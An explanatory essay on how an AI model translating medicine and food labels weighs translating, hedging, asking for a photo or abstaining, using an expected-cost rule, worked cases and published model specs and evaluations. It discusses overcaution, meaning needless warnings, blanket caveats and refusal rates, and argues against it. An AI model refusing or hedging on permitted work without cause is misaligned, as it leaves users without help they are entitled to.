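A traveller with a severe peanut allergy asks an assistant whether she can eat some biscuits. She could die if it wrongly tells her they are safe, but would lose perhaps an hour finding something else if it wrongly tells her to avoid them.

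Let *c* be the chance that the biscuits contain peanuts. Avoiding them loses her *B* minutes and eating them loses her *cH* minutes on average, so she should avoid them whenever *c* is above *B* ÷ *H*. If *B* is 60 and *H* is 100,000 (about ten weeks, averaged over reactions from mild to fatal), the threshold is 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. A 1% chance that a smudged word is "peanuts" is well above that, so she should avoid the biscuits.

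One recognised allergen therefore settles the question, even if the assistant can't read the rest of the label. To conclude that the manufacturer didn't add peanuts, the assistant needs all of the following:

- the complete ingredient list, including any separate allergen line
- text that it can read throughout
- a correct understanding of every term
- a law that requires the manufacturer to declare peanuts

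If each condition has a 99% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If a peanut ingredient is hidden in one in ten of the cases where something fails, the chance of missing it is about 0.4%, more than six times the threshold. Even when all four conditions hold, the factory may have contaminated the food. The most an assistant should tell her is "The manufacturer doesn't list peanuts as an ingredient", along with what any warning on the packet means.

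The South African system for nutrition warnings shows the same imbalance. Using text recognition alone, Nagayi and colleagues could issue 71 warnings for their 442 products but could clear only 12 products. After a multimodal model reread the unresolved parts, they could issue 115 warnings and clear 62 products. The gap may partly reflect that more of the products deserved a warning. But meeting one criterion is enough for a warning, while a product can be cleared only if every criterion is ruled out. If a product had no readable nutrition table, the human reviewers could clear it only if its ingredient list was complete, readable and free of any ingredient that could lead to a warning.

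### Inputs for three cases

The table gives illustrative inputs for three requests, followed by the expected cost of each response in minutes.

| | Spanish dosing label | Somali discharge instruction | Part of a German ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| *H* | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| *r* | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| *w* | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| *a* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *q* | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
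| *B* | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Translate plainly | 3 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Hedge | 4.1 | 1,965 | 2,002 |
| Ask for an image | 5 | 2,002 | 22 |
| Abstain | 60 | 60 | 60 |

### A Spanish dosing label

An English-speaking tourist in Madrid sends a sharp photo of a pharmacy label on a box of 400 mg ibuprofen tablets: *Tomar 1 comprimido cada 8 horas con comida.* The line is short, its words are common and Spanish is the language translation systems have usually handled best, so *p* is set at 1 in 1,000, which is a guess. The best recent test was too small to confirm a rate that low, and it covered translation into Spanish rather than from it.

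A plain translation costs 3 minutes on average, less than any other response. The assistant could reply:

"Take 1 tablet every 8 hours with food. (*Tomar 1 comprimido cada 8 horas con comida.*)"

The original line costs almost nothing to include, and it lets the tourist compare the numbers.

Suppose glare covers part of the 8, so that it could be a 3. Taking a tablet every 3 hours would mean eight a day instead of three. If *p* rises to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the expected loss is 150 minutes for a plain translation, 107 for a hedge and still only 5 for requesting another photo. Asking becomes better than translating once *p* is above *q* + *a* ÷ *H*, which is about 1 in 600. If the tourist has thrown the box away and can't take another photo, withholding the interval and sending her to a pharmacist has an expected loss of 60 minutes, still less than the hedge.

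### A Somali discharge instruction

A doctor types "Stop taking warfarin until the clinic calls you" and asks an AI assistant to translate it into Somali. Azure's Somali translations were very poor in the Seattle trial, and so were GPT-4o's in late 2024. Newer models are probably better, but no published count of harmful errors shows by how much, so *p* is set at 0.2.

The doctor can't read Somali, so *r* is close to zero. A photograph of the English wouldn't help either, because the assistant already has the full text. With an interpreter available by phone within the hour, abstaining costs 60 minutes and every other response costs around 2,000. The assistant could reply:

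"I haven't translated this line, because I can't be confident that the Somali would tell the patient to stop. Could you please ask a qualified interpreter to explain it before the patient leaves? Could you then ask the patient what they will do with their warfarin tonight?"

For a plain translation to be the better choice, *p* would have to be below 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6%.

The best choice also depends on *B*. Suppose the patient is at home at night with the English page, can't reach the hospital and asks an assistant to translate it. If there's a 30% chance that they would otherwise keep taking the warfarin, *B* is 0.3 × 10,000, or 3,000. Hedging now has the lowest expected loss, at 1,965. The assistant should translate the line and tell the patient to confirm it with the hospital as soon as someone answers. Even a poor translation is worth having here if it is less likely than the English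 page to cause the harm.

Whatever the result of the calculation, a US hospital may not hand over the same unreviewed translation, because federal rules require a qualified human translator to check it. The hospital also has less justification for doing so, because it can phone an interpreter, which lowers *B* again.

### Part of an ingredient list, typed by hand

A traveller in Germany with a severe peanut allergy types "Zucker, Weizenmehl, Palmöl, Kakao" and asks if she can eat the biscuits. The words mean sugar, wheat flour, palm oil and cocoa, none of which is a problem. But the list probably continues, and *p* is the chance that the part she didn't type includes peanuts.

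The hedge does better here than in the Somali case, because she can look for a German word on the packet even though she can't read the language. That's why *r* is 0.6. It still leaves a cost of about 2,000 minutes, because she might miss the word in small print. Asking for a photo costs 22. A single reply can do both:

"Don't eat these yet. The ingredients you typed are sugar, wheat flour, palm oil and cocoa, but this looks like only part of the list. Please photograph the whole list and any line near it that begins with *Kann* (may). *Erdnuss* and *Erdnüsse* mean peanut and peanuts, so if you see either word anywhere, you shouldn't eat these."

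The value of *q* depends on the allergen. EU law requires manufacturers to declare peanuts, so a complete photo would leave little doubt about whether the recipe contains them. It doesn't require them to declare sunflower seeds, so a minor ingredient could contain them without the label naming them. If she were allergic to sunflower seeds, *q* might be 0.002, and asking for a photo would have an expected loss of 202 minutes, compared with 60 for going without. Going without is better whenever *q* is above (60 − 2) ÷ 100,000, or about 1 in 1,700. The assistant should then tell her that she can't tell from the label whether the biscuits are safe, and that she should avoid them unless the manufacturer can confirm the ingredients.

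### Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. By default, a model should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the answer, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm. This is close to comparing *pH* with *a* + *qH*.

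In one example in that version, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The right response is to say that the label is hard to make out and ask for the name of the medicine, rather than refuse to answer or guess that the pill is ibuprofen. In another example, glare hides a printed paragraph, and the assistant asks the user to move the page or read it aloud. Reading aloud wouldn't work for most incoming translation, because a traveller who can't read Japanese can't read a Japanese label aloud and needs to send another photo instead.

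OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The expected-cost rule gives the same order whenever going without a translation is worse than reading a hedge and better than acting on an error. But an assistant can't use the ranking to choose between hedging and abstaining, because it doesn't know if its translation is right. Hedging could lead to the second-best outcome or the second-worst. Whether hedging is better than giving no answer depends on how likely the translation is to be wrong and how much worse a wrong one would be.

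Under another part of the October 2025 version, a model should supply a translation without comment if the developer asks for "just the translation" and will process the output with software. In OpenAI's coding example, a model that finds a possible bug should point it out to someone in a chat, but should leave it in without comment if a developer asked only for the modified code. The same rule could cause trouble for hospitals, because a model could return a doubtful translation of "hold the kidney medicine" in discharge instructions with no warning. A hospital building a translation tool should therefore ask for the translation and a separate list of doubtful words, and show both to the clinician.

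OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the update of 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

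Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about hard cases. A blurry photo of a pill bottle is one such easy case. A clear photo of a label in a language the model handles badly is harder, because nothing in the photo suggests a problem.

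Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), gives more weight to the downsides of being unhelpful. It says that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and it rejects hedging everything and refusing when in doubt. In the rule's terms, *B* is above zero and *w* also matters.

Askell and Carlsmith also explain why they generally prefer judgement to fixed rules. If Anthropic trained a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, the model might learn to put protecting itself above helping. Adding "consult a pharmacist" to every translated label could teach the same lesson. But they make an exception for errors so serious that people need to be able to predict and check a model's behaviour. Mistakes about doses and severe allergies are that serious, which is a good argument for a few firm rules, such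 as never guessing a missing number.

### How well recent models hedge, ask and refuse

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short prompts covering 225 parts of the spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each response from 1 to 7, counting 6 or 7 as compliant.

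| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, though some of the gain is because the document has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. But the test is weak evidence of how well models handle labels. It covers only text, so a model could score 87% and still guess at every blurry pill bottle. It also has fewer than three prompts for each part of the document and doesn't weight its everyday scenarios by how much harm a bad response would do.

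HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer. It scores responses against criteria written by physicians, and its themes include seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty. But it doesn't test translation, so a model could score well without being able to detect errors in its own Somali.

*HealMed* (2026) tested how well models answer medical questions in nine languages, using translations checked by physicians and other medical experts. Across 14 models, average accuracy on multiple-choice and similar questions was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash, had much smaller drops. Their average accuracy across Thai, Swahili and Zulu was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower than across the six languages with more text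 available.

Explicit refusals to answer open-ended questions were very rare. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The older GPT-4o refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English.

These figures don't show that models keep answering in languages they handle badly. GPT-5.4 scored about the same on open-ended questions in the three lower-resource languages as in the others (4.35 and 4.31 out of 5), so it had little reason to refuse more often there. The models that did much worse in those languages were open or specialised medical ones, and *HealMed* gives refusal rates only for commercial models. *HealMed* also doesn't count a response as a refusal if it contains any useful information, so its refusal rates can't show how often a model hedged or withheld part of an answer.

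### If every translation carries a warning

People stop reading warnings that are usually irrelevant. Each unnecessary warning makes users less likely to act on the next one, so *r* in the rule isn't fixed.

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 translations, 20 of which contain a harmful error, and each warning takes users 2 minutes. If every translation carries a warning, users might catch only 5% of the errors, so they would spend 2,000 minutes to catch one. Now suppose the assistant warns about only 50 translations, including 15 of the 20 with errors, and names the doubtful words each time. If users catch 40% of the errors it flags, they catch six and spend 100 minutes. Users are safer overall, even though five of the errors carry no warning.

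These numbers are invented, and no published experiment seems to have measured how quickly people start ignoring warnings on translations. The argument still supports a high bar for hedging. In October 2025, OpenAI suggested a sensible one, which is to express uncertainty when it would, or should, change what the user does.

Developers also have commercial reasons to remove warnings. OpenAI reported that its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and it credited user feedback. Cutting boilerplate should make the remaining warnings more noticeable. But a user who never learns that a dose was wrong won't complain about a missing caveat, so user feedback is a poor guide to which caveats are unnecessary. Developers should test specific warnings about doses and allergens separately before and after such an update.

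### Whether a model can estimate its own chance of error

The rule depends on *p*, and a model's estimate of how likely its translation is to be wrong may be inaccurate. A model is well calibrated if about 99% of the lines it rates as 99% certain are right. An error that produces a bad translation can also lead the model to rate that translation as highly certain.

Checking calibration at the levels needed here would take a lot of testing. If reviewers find no harmful errors in *n* lines, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 600, the threshold for the Spanish label, they would need around 1,800 lines with no harmful errors. For the allergen threshold of 1 in 1,700, they would need about 5,000. The lines would also have to come from the same model, language pair and kind of text, and the developer might replace the model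 before the reviewers finished.

So an assistant shouldn't act on a precise figure for *p*, and it often doesn't need one. In the Somali case, abstaining is best for any *p* above 0.6%, whether the true value is 2% or 90%. In the German case, asking is best for any *p* above 0.05%.

The Spanish label is more sensitive, but a small misjudgement there does little harm. If *p* is really 3 in 1,000, the expected loss is 9 minutes from translating plainly and 5 from asking. Gross overconfidence is more dangerous. If the assistant treats a misread digit as 99.9% certain when the chance of error is 5%, the expected loss rises from 5 minutes to 150.

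An assistant can guard against this by relying on things it can check instead of on its own confidence. Nagayi and colleagues' screening system abstained according to fixed rules about evidence, whatever the model's confidence, so they didn't test calibration. The final system's 97% accuracy was measured on only 39 decisions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 99.5%.

For translation, similar conditions could look like this:

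| What the assistant can check | Response |
|---|---|
| The text is complete and legible, the numbers match, separate checks agree, and tests in this language have gone well | Translate plainly, with any dosing line in the original beside it |
| A legible word has more than one possible meaning, and the user can ask someone or look for the word on the packet | Hedge |
| Text that could change the user's decision is missing or unreadable, and the user still has the packet | Ask for an image |
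| Checks disagree about a dose or a prohibition, and someone qualified is within reach | Withhold that line and any that depend on it |
| The user wants to know if a food is safe, but the law doesn't require the manufacturer to declare that allergen | Translate the list, but don't call the food safe |

Developers can test conditions like these one at a time, for example by covering a digit in 1,000 photographs and counting how often the assistant asks about it. An error that reads fluently could still pass every check. If nobody has measured how often that happens in a given language, an assistant shouldn't rely only on agreement between its own checks when translating a dose.
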